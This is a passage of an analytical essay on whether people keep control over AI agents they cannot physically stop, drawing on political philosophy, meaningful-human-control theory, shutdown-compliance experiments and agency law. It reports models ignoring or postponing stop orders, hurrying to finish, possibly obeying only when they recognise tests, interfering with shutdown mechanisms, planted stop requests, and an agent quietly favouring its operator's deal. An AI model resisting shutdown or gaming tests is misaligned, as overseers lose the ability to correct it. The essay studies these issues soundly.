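A person can influence an agent without controlling it. An owner can tell her agent to pay suppliers later, and it will, or sooner if she changes her mind. A supplier may discover that the agent pays invoices marked "urgent" first, and mark all of his that way. This gets him paid sooner, but he can't make the agent pay a rival first or stop paying altogether.

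Cooperation lasts only as long as it suits both sides. A stationer's agent delivers paper to a firm because the firm pays for it. If the firm's owner asked that agent to send the next delivery to a charity at the stationer's expense, the agent would have no reason to agree. But her own agent would send the firm's spare paper to the charity if she told it to.

These cases count against step 4, because trust and control can exist together. The owner who reads the accounts every evening trusts the agent to record payments honestly and to carry out her corrections, just as a driver trusts her brakes. Control through obedience always includes some trust, so the owner needs to know how good her evidence for that trust is and whether she would find out in time if it were misplaced.

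### The kindly master

Even if the owner can direct her agent reliably, she might object to depending on its willingness to obey. Pettit developed a similar objection in political philosophy, drawing on a republican tradition dating back to ancient Rome. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes his 1997 definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "on an arbitrary basis", in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to consider the other's interests as the other sees them.

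Having the power is what counts, whether or not anyone uses it. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the example of an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about politics but lets her say what she likes at election time. She can do so only because the employer allows it. In the seventeenth century, Algernon Sidney wrote that "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world". In 1766, the British Parliament gave in to American complaints and repealed the Stamp Act, but declared that it had full power to make laws binding the colonies. According to Pettit, this claim particularly enraged the colonists.

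Sparrow applies the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, described in 1970 what might happen if computers got control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers who worry about superintelligence have focused on making it friendly, so that it would keep caring about human interests. Sparrow replies that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". A friendly superintelligence could interfere in people's choices at will, so it would dominate them however well it treated them.

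Sparrow considers the suggestion that a friendly AI could ask people what they want and carry it out, as government officials carry out laws. In his view, citizens are free only if power is "hostage to reason". The government has to justify what it does in terms they accept, and they have to be able to check its power if they aren't convinced, as a last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence might well offer justifications, but the usual assumption is that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. Sparrow expects people to start working to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners, and to find it hard to make plans while worrying about its reaction.

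His argument doesn't extend to every agent that people can't switch off. The bookkeeping agent could cause its clients serious trouble, but they can take their work elsewhere and their banks can refuse its payments. Pettit's standard requires only enough security for people to look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and he thinks social norms or the prospect of ostracism can sometimes provide it. An owner who avoided giving her agent unwelcome orders for fear of what it might do to her would not meet this standard.

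Someone can also have considerable control over an agent that dominates her. A genie devoted to its owner might carry out her every wish and undo any she regretted, but she would have no defence against it if its devotion ended. Her control covers a wide range of orders and circumstances, but not a change in the genie's attitude. The sceptic's argument and Sparrow's both depend on the possibility of such a change. That possibility shows that her control has a limit, which may be a very serious one, but the sceptic is wrong to infer that she has no control at all.

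### What would answer Sparrow

Sparrow thinks people would remain free only if the AI could not act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to. People would still be at the mercy of an AI that could harm them if it wanted to, even if it never would.

He doubts this solution would work. He is unsure whether something with fixed limits on its desires would be an agent at all, or whether people could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent might also make a mistaken idea of people's interests permanent.

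Luck has a good answer to those who doubt that an AI with limits on what it can want is still an agent. Many accounts of God describe an agent that cannot want anything immoral, and people who couldn't want to torture a child are still agents. Whether anyone could impose such limits is a harder question, and we can't answer it by arguing about what "agent" means.

Designers who build a permanent idea of human interests into an agent may get it wrong. They might reduce that danger by making the agent permanently accept correction instead. An agent that couldn't want to resist correction wouldn't have to know what people will want in fifty years. But people would also need to be able to replace it. Pettit considers a state run by a robot that has no will and does whatever citizens might wish. He objects that the robot couldn't keep the law up to date, and that later generations would be subject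 to the will of those who introduced the robot unless they could decide whether to keep it. If only one person were entitled to correct the agent, that person could use it to dominate everyone else, even if the agent itself dominated no one.

Pettit argues that a state can have power over people without dominating them, even if its rulers are imperfect. He starts with the example of a person who wants to travel less at weekends, so she gives a friend her passport and tells him to return it only at a week's notice. When she later asks for it for a sudden trip, the friend refuses. The friend has interfered with her choice but hasn't dominated her, because he is using his power on her terms.

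Citizens can't each set their own terms for the state, so Pettit proposes that they share equally in limiting what it does, through elections, courts, independent auditors, the press and protest. He calls this control, and it doesn't require citizens to consent to every law or give the state commands as a single body. If these limits work well enough, someone who loses out from a decision can regard it as bad luck rather than the act of a master.

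People can limit an AI agent in similar ways if others keep enough power over it, as the bookkeeping agent's clients and their banks do. If a superintelligence could defeat every outside limit, the only limits left would be on what it could want, and nobody knows how to guarantee those. Sparrow's argument therefore remains hard to answer for the kind of AI he has in mind.

Luck mainly responds that some domination may be acceptable. He imagines a future in which humanity has become decadent and fearful and sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it. An AI unable to act against human interests would let this happen, but a friendly AI with that ability would intervene. Luck thinks the future with the intervention is better, even though the AI dominates humanity. He compares the AI to a parent, who should give a child as much freedom as possible while keeping the power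 to intervene.

This is an argument that losing control could sometimes be worthwhile. It doesn't show that people would still have control, and in Luck's example they plainly don't. The argument also works only if the AI intervenes for the right reasons, and people who couldn't overrule the AI would have to hope it did. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent for this.

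### The order "Disobey!"

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that control would fail even if an AI obeyed. He distinguishes four types of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who says "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | It stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | It stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder |
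| Aligned | It guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | It doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout |

Under delegated control, as Yampolskiy says, the AI is in control. Aligned control depends on whether the car correctly guesses why the passenger wants to stop. If the passenger had smelled smoke, the rest stop might be too far away.

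Yampolskiy argues against explicit control by imagining an AI that is given the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, so it violates the order. If it disobeys, it also violates the order. He concludes that the AI is uncontrolled either way.

The paradox does show that no agent can obey every possible order. But a soldier can't obey an order to disobey that very order either, and his sergeant doesn't lose command of him by giving it. An AI could report that it can't carry out the order and wait for another. If the next order were "Stop", the paradox wouldn't prevent the AI from stopping. The paradox would also arise if the person giving the order had her hand on an off switch, so it doesn't support the sceptic's view that force provides the control that obedience can't.

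Yampolskiy claims only that people can't have both complete control and safety with 100 percent certainty. He accepts that a simple noughts-and-crosses program is fully controllable, and that a more capable system with some autonomy could be very beneficial with limited risk. He rejects anything less than certainty for superintelligence because, when human survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". That is a claim about how much risk people should accept, and someone could agree with it without being persuaded by the paradox.

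His examples also illustrate a trade-off between obedience and safety. A car that stops immediately on a highway when told to is more obedient than one that pulls over first, but it is also more dangerous. Most passengers would prefer the car that pulls over, and they could still stop it.

### Whether more control is always better

The sceptic assumes people should want as much control as possible. Nyholm (2023), in *A new control problem?*, finds the same attitude in writers on AI such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, and questions it. He argues that some forms of control are good, perhaps even for their own sake, but that control over other people is ethically problematic. As Chin and colleagues summarise his view, self-control is usually good but slavery is not, so some forms of control over AI may not be good either.

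Nyholm is particularly concerned with humanoid robots. If an AI agent were a person, or enough like one, making it unable even to want to disobey would be a way of dominating it. Sparrow likewise sees a "profound tension" between AI's freedom and people's own. But this objection to having such control doesn't show that people couldn't have it.

Chin and colleagues report that Vacek, replying to Nyholm in 2023, suggested that people should have limited yet considerable control over AI. Limits may be justified even if an agent is not a person. The owner of the accountancy firm might order her agent to move her clients' wages into her own account. If it refused, she would have less control over it, but her clients would be better off. If it refused only orders like this one, it would still stop when she told it to. If it also refused to stop, she could no longer correct it, even when it had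 mistaken a legitimate order for theft.

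## Tests of whether a human still has control

The owner of the accountancy firm has mostly seen her bookkeeping agent do its ordinary work, and an agent that would ignore an order to stop could do that work just as well. If she believes hers would obey, she may be right, but to find out whether she controls it, she needs to know what to look for and how much evidence would be enough.

### A standard for weapons that nobody can recall

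The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves once launched. Critics doubted that such weapons could tell combatants from civilians, and some thought it wrong in principle for a machine to decide who dies. Critics also feared a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, but no person is responsible. The campaign group Article 36 proposed that humans should keep control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. By November 2015, nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons.

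Many scholars and policy-makers accepted the principle of meaningful human control, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argued that a human's presence is not enough for control. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the process, but has too little information and too few options to direct it.

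They started from guidance control, which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza described in 1998 to explain when people are responsible for their own actions. A person has guidance control over an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. To respond to reasons, the process must let the person recognise a strong reason to act differently, and act on it, in a wide enough range of circumstances. A woman with severe agoraphobia may see a stranger collapse in the street and know that she ought to help, but be unable to go outside. She lacks guidance control because she can't act on the reason she recognises. The requirement that the process be the person's own rules out cases such as brainwashing.

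Fischer and Ravizza don't require the person to be able to bring about those other circumstances. They consider them only to learn what the actual process is like. Their account is therefore useful for agents that nobody can physically stop, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone could overpower them.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and they give two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. The tracing condition requires that an outcome can be traced to at least one person who designs or uses the system, understands what it can do, and appreciates their responsibility for it.

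The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose someone looks at a stopped clock that shows three o'clock, and it happens to be three. Her belief is true, but she would have believed the same thing at four, so she doesn't know what time it is. For Nozick, a belief counts as knowledge only if it tracks the facts, meaning that she would have believed something different if the facts had been different.

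Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It classified new pictures correctly, but only by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. An agent can likewise do the right thing for months by responding to a feature that merely accompanies the right reason, and no one can tell this from its record until a case arises where one is present without the other.

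The people whose reasons a system tracks may be its designers or legislators, for example, rather than its user. Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since the humans in control may have bad aims.

Tracing can place responsibility on people who aren't in control at the crucial moment. A drunk driver may be unable to make decisions at the wheel, but he is responsible for having chosen to drink when he knew he would drive. Pilots rely on automatic collision avoidance in emergencies that leave them a split second to act. They have a duty to check beforehand that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they may need to do, but they also depend on engineers and inspectors, so an engineer or inspector may be responsible for an accident.

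The owner of the accountancy firm can't watch every payment, but she decided to give the agent access to her clients' accounts. If she understood what it might do with that access, a wrong payment traces back to her decision. If neither she nor the provider's engineers knew the agent could rent its own servers, nobody understood the system well enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

Neither condition explicitly requires an off switch, so an agent that nobody can physically stop could, in principle, be under meaningful human control. Showing that it is would be harder, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons.

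### Matching responsibility to ability

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) turned tracking and tracing into properties that engineers can design for. One of these properties, which they take from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues, is that a person's ability to control a system should be at least as great as their authority over it, and their authority at least as great as their responsibility for it.

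The driver of an automated car may have the authority to take the wheel at any time, but if the car warns her of a crash only at the last second, she lacks the ability to use that authority. A manager with the final say on hiring is in much the same position if he approves whatever the software recommends without assessing the candidates himself.

The owner of the bookkeeping agent is responsible to her clients for their employees' wages, and she has the authority to order the agent to stop. Her ability to control it depends on whether it would obey and how much the banks would help. If the agent wouldn't obey and the banks wouldn't help, her main role would be to take the blame. She could increase her ability by arranging more help from the banks, or the firm could shift some responsibility to the provider, if the provider can change the agent. But if nobody has enough ability, no division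 of responsibility will satisfy the rule, and the remaining option is not to use the agent for that work.

### Which reasons an agent should track

The tracking condition depends on what counts as a "reason". Suppose the owner wants to withhold a payment because she believes a supplier has billed her twice, but she has misread the invoices and owes the money. Philosophers call her belief a motivating reason because it moves her to act. The fact that she owes the money is a normative reason, which counts in favour of paying whether or not she knows it. An agent would withhold the payment if it tracked her motivating reasons, but make it if it tracked the normative ones.

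Guidance control seems to concern normative reasons (good reasons to act) rather than motivating ones. An addict's behaviour closely follows his cravings, but he can't respond to the good reasons for giving up the drug. If meaningful human control works the same way, an agent should track what its principal has good reason to want. But such an agent would overrule her whenever she was wrong and it knew better, so it might be under meaningful human control in this sense and still not do as she directed.

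Checking whether an agent tracks normative reasons may also fail to identify who is in control. Some moral theories hold that everyone has the same basic reasons to act, such as reducing suffering. If they are right, an agent that tracks its owner's reasons tracks a stranger's equally well, so its behaviour gives no grounds for holding the owner responsible rather than the stranger.

Tracking requires a system to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them against each other and act on the result. But sometimes the reasons don't favour any one option, and Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that this is a problem for both tracking and tracing.

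The accountancy firm might have spare cash, for instance, and could either pay a struggling supplier early or keep a larger reserve. Perhaps neither option is better, and adding ten pounds to the reserve wouldn't change that. Whichever the agent chose, it would be responding to reasons as well as anyone could. Yet the owner might care a great deal about the choice, because it reflects what kind of firm she runs. Kozlovski distinguishes between being to blame for a decision, having to explain it, and having it express one's own values. If the agent had picked the reserve, the owner might well have to explain the choice to the supplier, but it would hardly express her values.

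If a person tells an agent under her control to pay a supplier, it will do so even when the reasons for and against don't settle whether it should. Choices like this are a good test of control because the agent's own judgement can't explain why it did what she said.

### Setting the terms in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of meaningful human control to AI agents. It gives the example of a research group head whose agent handles her correspondence, sorting messages and drafting replies at a rate of dozens an hour. If she approved each action, she would lose most of the agent's benefit, but if she only reviewed overall patterns, she would be too late to stop it from sending a journalist something confidential.

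One proposal is for the human to exercise much of her control before the agent starts. She writes a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints and values, and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she reads the agent's logs and justifications and revises the agenda for next time.

The agenda is meant to make the agent track distal reasons, a term Baum and colleagues take from earlier work on self-driving cars. These are the more remote plans and commitments behind an action. A self-driving car may brake and change lanes perfectly but not take into account that its passenger would rather arrive safely than quickly. A human secretary learns many such reasons through training and conversation, and her employer can ask whether she understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues think people can't rely on this with an AI agent, so the principal has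 to write the reasons down.

Baum and colleagues hold that the principal must answer for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This suits agents that may later be impossible to stop, since she can take those precautions while she can still decide not to start the agent. But the agenda also specifies when a human should step in while the agent is working, and stepping in achieves little if the agent carries on. They therefore list compliance among the points where their method can fail, along with writing the agenda, translating it into something the agent can follow, and inspecting the results.

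### A benevolent agent that nobody can correct

Suppose the bookkeeping agent became extremely good at judging what was best for the firm, its clients and their employees. It would pay the right people on time and adjust its plans when circumstances changed. It would also ignore every order, though it would already be doing whatever a wise order required.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that achieving worthy human goals isn't enough to put a system under meaningful human control. A system that achieves them without responding to reasons is, they say, like a person acting under the influence of powerful drugs. Requiring a system to respond to reasons excludes an agent that follows a fixed routine with good results. It doesn't exclude the benevolent agent, at least if the reasons are normative ones, because that agent's behaviour would change if those reasons changed. The benevolent agent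 might also pass the tracing condition, if an engineer understood what it would do and accepted responsibility for it.

A defender of tracking could say that an order is itself a reason, so an agent that ignores all orders fails to track something important. It is plausible that orders matter, but this defence works only if the owner's decision counts even when she has decided badly. In that case, her control depends on her authority to decide, however well the agent responds to everything else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can also point out that they offer necessary conditions for control and don't claim they are sufficient.

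The benevolent agent fails the rule about ability more directly. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people to have a reasonable way to overrule an agent and set it new goals, and nobody has that with this agent. Someone who only watched it work might never discover this. To tell a controllable agent from one that merely has good judgement, someone has to give it orders that its own judgement doesn't already support.

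### A test by command

The simplest test is to tell an agent to stop and see what it does. It may stop for reasons other than the instruction, so the tester has to vary the instruction to rule them out. The tester also needs to know what the agent does without any instruction, in case it was about to stop anyway.

| Feature of the order | Example with the bookkeeping agent | What the right response rules out |
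|---|---|---|
| It goes against the task | Stop the payroll halfway, with nothing wrong in the accounts | The agent stops only when it agrees or when stopping suits its goal |
| It comes late | Stop with one payment left out of 300 | The agent obeys only until it has nearly finished |
| It is costly | Stop, and lose a discount that ends today | The agent obeys only when obedience costs its task nothing |
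| Nobody seems to be watching | Pay nothing over the weekend, when the logs appear to be off | The agent obeys only when it expects someone to check |
| It changes the agent's course | Carry on, but pay the suppliers before the staff | The agent can halt but nobody can steer it |
| It comes from someone without authority | A stranger's email says to stop, and the agent should carry on | The agent stops for anyone |

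A successful result rules out an explanation only within the range tested. An agent that gives up a £50 discount when told to might not give up £50,000. The features also need testing together, because an agent could obey late orders and costly orders but not an order that was both.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a standard for interruption under which people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse what an agent does, and the agent can't tamper with the means of doing so. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) presents a benchmark for redirection, built from 165 tasks on websites for shopping, maps, coding and the like. Partway through a task, a simulated user adds, revises or withdraws a requirement. An agent that could only halt might do perfectly in a shutdown trial but fail all of these tasks.

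### Agents that noticed the order and carried on

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents a harmless task, checking the health of a server, and told them to halt after their first or second command. The agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, stopped in none of the 40 trials. In half the trials, the order appeared in the output of the agent's own command, and no agent mentioned it. In the other half, it arrived as a message in the conversation, and all 20 agents acknowledged it but still finished the job. All 20 agents in a comparison group that received no order also finished.

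An agent can therefore fail the command test either by overlooking an order or by reading it and continuing. A clearer message might help with the first failure, but not with the second.

GPT-4o-mini withdrew every time the server asked it to stay out before it had begun, but it never stopped once it was working. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped mid-task in 80 percent of trials with the same set-up. A separate program that ended the run whenever the order to stop appeared halted all 120 agents, across six models, while only 23 percent stopped by themselves on the same task. However, that program is a physical stop, and using it requires control of the software running the agent.

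Munirathinam's study is small, and its models are so old that the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. *ShutdownMod*, whose authors include Thornley, reports a much larger experiment on newer models. The researchers took recordings of agents at work, cut each recording at some point, inserted a request to shut down, and asked a model to respond as the agent. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. They tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three sources, with six versions of the request at ten positions, for a total of 63,000 trials.

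The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of trials on software repairs, 3.6 percent on command-line tasks, and 1.4 percent on recorded sessions with real developers. The first two sets of tasks come from the public benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2. No model complied every time. Results for a single model varied widely between settings. Qwen 3.8 27B, for example, failed in 0.9 percent of the software repairs and 11.7 percent of the command-line tasks.

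Shutdown orders failed more often late in the recording in only one setting, software repairs, where the failure rate rose from 0.3 percent in the first tenth to 1.2 percent in the last. The rate peaked around the middle and then fell on command-line tasks, and it hardly changed in the developer sessions. Some models did write that they were nearly finished. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed that one request was genuine and then postponed the shutdown because its completed work was still "unsubmitted".

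The wording of the order also mattered. One version warned that the agent had used 95 percent of its computing budget and must stop at once. Kimi treated this as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In most failures on the two benchmarks, the model issued its next command without refusing the order, so monitoring only for refusals would have missed them.

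### Whether the agents doubted the order

A critic could say that many of these agents were not resisting shutdown. They may have been unsure whether the order was genuine, or thought their original instructions took priority. Doubt about an order is reasonable, since outsiders can plant false instructions in the files and web pages that agents read.

Before they added the signature check, the *ShutdownMod* researchers gave the same seven models the same six requests as plain text, using each request once per benchmark task. They also planted stop requests in data that the agents read while working, where the right response was to carry on. The results for the command-line tasks were as follows.

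| Model | Failed to stop, with a signature check | Failed to stop, without one | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

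Fable 5 looks disobedient in the trials without a signature check but perfectly obedient in those with one. It also ignored nearly all the planted requests, which suggests that it was careful about whose orders it followed. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped for both its operator and an intruder. An agent that any stranger could halt would be of little use to its owner, but a test that counts only stops can score it above an agent that is more careful about whose orders it follows.

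The critic is therefore right about a good part of the failures, though the comparison probably overstates how much the signature helped, because the instructions that explained the check also told the model who its operator was and how to respond. Doubt about whether the request was genuine can't explain all the failures either, since 61 percent of those in the developer sessions came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. Some of those may be less serious than they sound. In 18.5 percent of the developer-session failures whose reasons the researchers classified, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

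The trial gave the models no opportunity to prevent the shutdown request, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would have passed. Carey and Everitt's condition, shutdown instructability, forbids this kind of influence. In other experiments that *ShutdownMod* cites, some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism. The trial also recorded the models' replies without shutting anything down, and it didn't vary whether the models seemed to be under observation.

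### What 300 stops can show

Suppose an agent passes every test. If it has stopped 300 times out of 300, the owner might conclude that it always will. But an agent with a small chance of failure could easily produce the same record. If it fails with probability p each time, independently of the other times, the probability of 300 stops in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, statisticians set this equal to 5 percent:

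(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a test gives about 300 stop orders and the agent obeys them all, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, about ten in a thousand such agents would carry on after an order to stop. When no stop fails, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of stops, so lowering it to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 stops. Even at 0.1 percent, the chance that all thousand agents would stop is only about 37 percent. That figure assumes the agents fail independently, which may not be true of copies of one model.

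The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the situations that matter. Without the signature check, Grok 4.6 stopped in all 300 of its software repair trials, but those trials used only 50 tasks, each with six versions of the request. If the model always responded the same way to all six versions of a task, the 300 trials would count as only 50 independent ones, and the upper limit would be nearly 6 percent.

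Grok's failure rate on command-line tasks was 7.3 percent, which is above either limit. This is consistent with the limits, which apply only to software repairs like those in the test. *ShutdownMod* reports an interval of 0.0 to 0.0 percent for Grok on those repairs. This shouldn't reassure anyone, because the interval comes from repeatedly resampling the tested tasks, which cannot produce a failure that never occurred.

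### Obedience that disappears when it matters

More tests don't help if the disposition being tested disappears when someone needs it. A fire alarm whose wiring melts just below the temperature that sets it off will ring whenever someone presses the test button, but in a fire it will fail before it can ring. Philosophers call a disposition finkish if the condition that should trigger it also removes it.

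An agent's disposition to stop could be finkish in a similar way. A firm might have a program that attaches a long report on the emergency to any order to stop its agent. The report could be so long that the agent loses track of the rule that such orders take priority, just when it needs that rule. Short test orders with no report would never reveal the fault.

Before an emergency, this agent might well be disposed to stop when told. But its owner doesn't have control over it in an emergency, because it would carry on if she told it to stop. She therefore can't establish control just by inspecting the agent beforehand, even if she could read its dispositions directly. She would have to send the order as she really would, with everything that would normally come with it.

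An agent might also obey only when it recognises a test. If a model stopped in all 300 of its tests but recognised 270 of them, only the other 30 would show how it behaves when it thinks an order is real. With no failures in those 30, the upper limit on its failure rate for such orders would be almost 10 percent.

*ShutdownMod* checked how recognisable its tests were by having two other models estimate how likely each recording was to come from an evaluation. Recordings from the two benchmarks scored above 0.9 even before the shutdown request. The developer sessions averaged 0.43 before the request and 0.79 with it, so the request made them look much more like evaluations. However, genuine recordings of ordinary use averaged 0.81, so the two models rated the developer sessions no higher than real work.

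The failure rate in the developer sessions was between the rates on the two benchmarks, so the trial gives no clear sign that models behaved better when a test was easier to recognise. The evidence is weak either way, because the settings also differed in how the models responded and how the researchers scored them. The judges were also not the models under test, which might have responded to clues the judges missed.

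### How strong the wider evidence is

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to people losing control, including self-preservation, deception and autonomous replication. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and would apply outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

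They conclude that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. None of the studies received the top rating for how well its findings would apply in the real world.

The evidence on self-preservation came from two studies that put models in artificial crises. In one, a harmful action was the only way for the model to keep pursuing its goal, so the model might have been solving the problem as set, or playing a role, without any general tendency to preserve itself. The two studies of autonomous replication had opposite results. A model would need situational awareness to recognise a test. The best study found evidence against models having this awareness, but Uuk and colleagues say more generous scoring would reverse their overall verdict on it.

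The review covers models released up to the middle of 2025, so it can't show what newer ones would do. It also favoured influential studies, and striking positive results tend to attract more attention than negative ones. Its modest conclusion is more notable because even a selection tilted towards alarming results produced only weak evidence that agents resist control. But this doesn't show that people have control. An owner who relies on her agent's obedience needs positive evidence that it would obey.

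Uuk and colleagues doubt that researchers could responsibly make a fully realistic test of the most dangerous behaviour. Real incidents avoid this problem, but they seldom show whether a human still had control. The intrusion at Hugging Face, for instance, provides little evidence of whether the agents would have obeyed an order to stop, because the company, according to Perez, ended it without knowing whose agents they were.

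The owner of the accountancy firm can get more realistic evidence from her own work. Whenever she has a genuine reason to interrupt the agent, she can record what she ordered, how far the agent had got and whether it stopped. These orders are real, so an agent that dismissed one as a test would be wrong. She could also add an unannounced stop each week, at a time when a short delay wouldn't leave anyone unpaid. A year of weekly stops without a failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at a little under 6 percent, and reaching 300 stops would take almost six years. If the provider updated the model in the meantime, her earlier results would be evidence about the old version.

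## Comparisons with legal control

Courts often have to decide whether someone controls a person or thing they can't physically hold. They have ruled on employees, soldiers in a foreign country, a wreck at the bottom of the Atlantic, and cars. These rulings show what lawyers count as control when nobody can use force. The owner of the accountancy firm could use some of the same criteria, although she couldn't learn from the rulings whether her bookkeeping agent would stop if she told it to.

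### A right that nobody has to use

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is the standard summary of United States law on agents and principals. Under its definition, someone becomes a principal when she and another person agree that the other person will act on her behalf and subject to her control.

In agency law, control is a right that exists even if the principal never uses it. A lawyer is still his client's agent even if the client gives him no instructions during a long case. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote an official comment that this right presupposes that the principal can, throughout the relationship, assess the agent's performance, give it instructions, and end the relationship by revoking the agent's authority.

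These three abilities are close to the working definition of control. The client also resembles Frankfurt's coasting driver, except that the driver's brake works when he presses it. A lawyer can breach the duty to follow lawful instructions. The client then has grounds to sue or dismiss the lawyer, but this right doesn't get the instruction carried out.

Agency law also deals with incomplete instructions. In an example from Desai and Riedl, an employer tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get a document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier service, although two others charge $100 and $75. His authority to do so depends on whether he reasonably believed his employer would want it. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a similar case in which the employer had set a $100 limit, so an agent who spent $150 might have to pay the extra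 $50 himself. A firm can't recover the money from an AI bookkeeping agent that overspends, so the firm would bear the loss.

Riedl and Desai also point out that a human agent agrees to be under the principal's control, whereas software doesn't. This is a reason not to treat software as an agent in the full legal sense. Training can still make software follow instructions without its consent, but the owner then lacks the evidence that consent provides. When a lawyer agrees to take a case, the client has evidence that the lawyer understands what he has promised and knows what he could lose by breaking the promise.

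For this reason, Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of harms to avoid, rather than proposing to apply it directly to AI agents, and look for solutions in software engineering. Programs usually interact through application programming interfaces (APIs), which accept some requests and reject others. Desai and Riedl think these limits are arguably stronger than the discipline the law imposes on human agents. That is plausible for payments, which have to go through a bank's system, but less so for work an agent can do entirely on servers it rents.

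They also argue that developers should train AI agents to be loyal, as the law requires human agents to be. Suppose an agent finds an item for a shopper at $425 and at $450, and buys it at the higher price because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. The shopper sees only that the agent bought the item for less than her limit of $500. She has no reason to correct the agent, although she would if she knew about the cheaper offer.

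### Withdrawing authority

A principal can revoke an agent's authority even if she promised not to. Under the Restatement, the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. But the agent may still have apparent authority, the power to bind the principal in dealings with people who reasonably believe, because of something she said or did, that the agent acts for her. Apparent authority ends only when that belief is no longer reasonable.

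Suppose a firm's owner tells her bookkeeping agent on Monday morning that it no longer acts for the firm, and the agent ignores her. At noon it orders £3,000 of software from a supplier it has dealt with for years. The supplier doesn't know the agent has been dismissed, so the firm may well have to pay. That afternoon the owner writes to tell the supplier. When the agent places the same order on Tuesday, the supplier can't hold the firm to it, because the supplier now knows the agent has no authority to order.

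The owner can therefore deprive the agent's acts of legal effect without finding the agent or getting it to obey, provided she tells the right people and they refuse to deal with it. This may be the most useful thing she can take from agency law. Under the Restatement, an agent also needs authority to appoint a subagent. If a similar rule applied to software, a copy that the agent started without permission would never have actual authority. But a supplier probably couldn't tell the copy from the original, so the owner would still have to send out her warnings.

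Withdrawing authority affects only what the agent does in the firm's name. An agent with its own money can rent a server without claiming to act for anyone, and the host may not ask. The owner's letters may take a day to arrive and be read, while a payment takes a minute. If the agent has already made a wrong payment, the firm may be entitled to get the money back, but someone still has to recover it.

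The Restatement does recognise some powers that the person who gave them can't withdraw. For example, a borrower might give a lender the power to sell her van if she doesn't repay a loan. The power would protect the lender very little if the borrower could cancel it at will. The Restatement distinguishes this power from an agent's authority because it exists for the benefit of the lender or someone else. If the owner could neither revoke the bookkeeping agent's powers nor persuade anyone to refuse it, the agent would in this respect be more like the lender than the owner's lawyer, except that the owner never agreed to give it a power she couldn't take back.

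### A commander far from his troops

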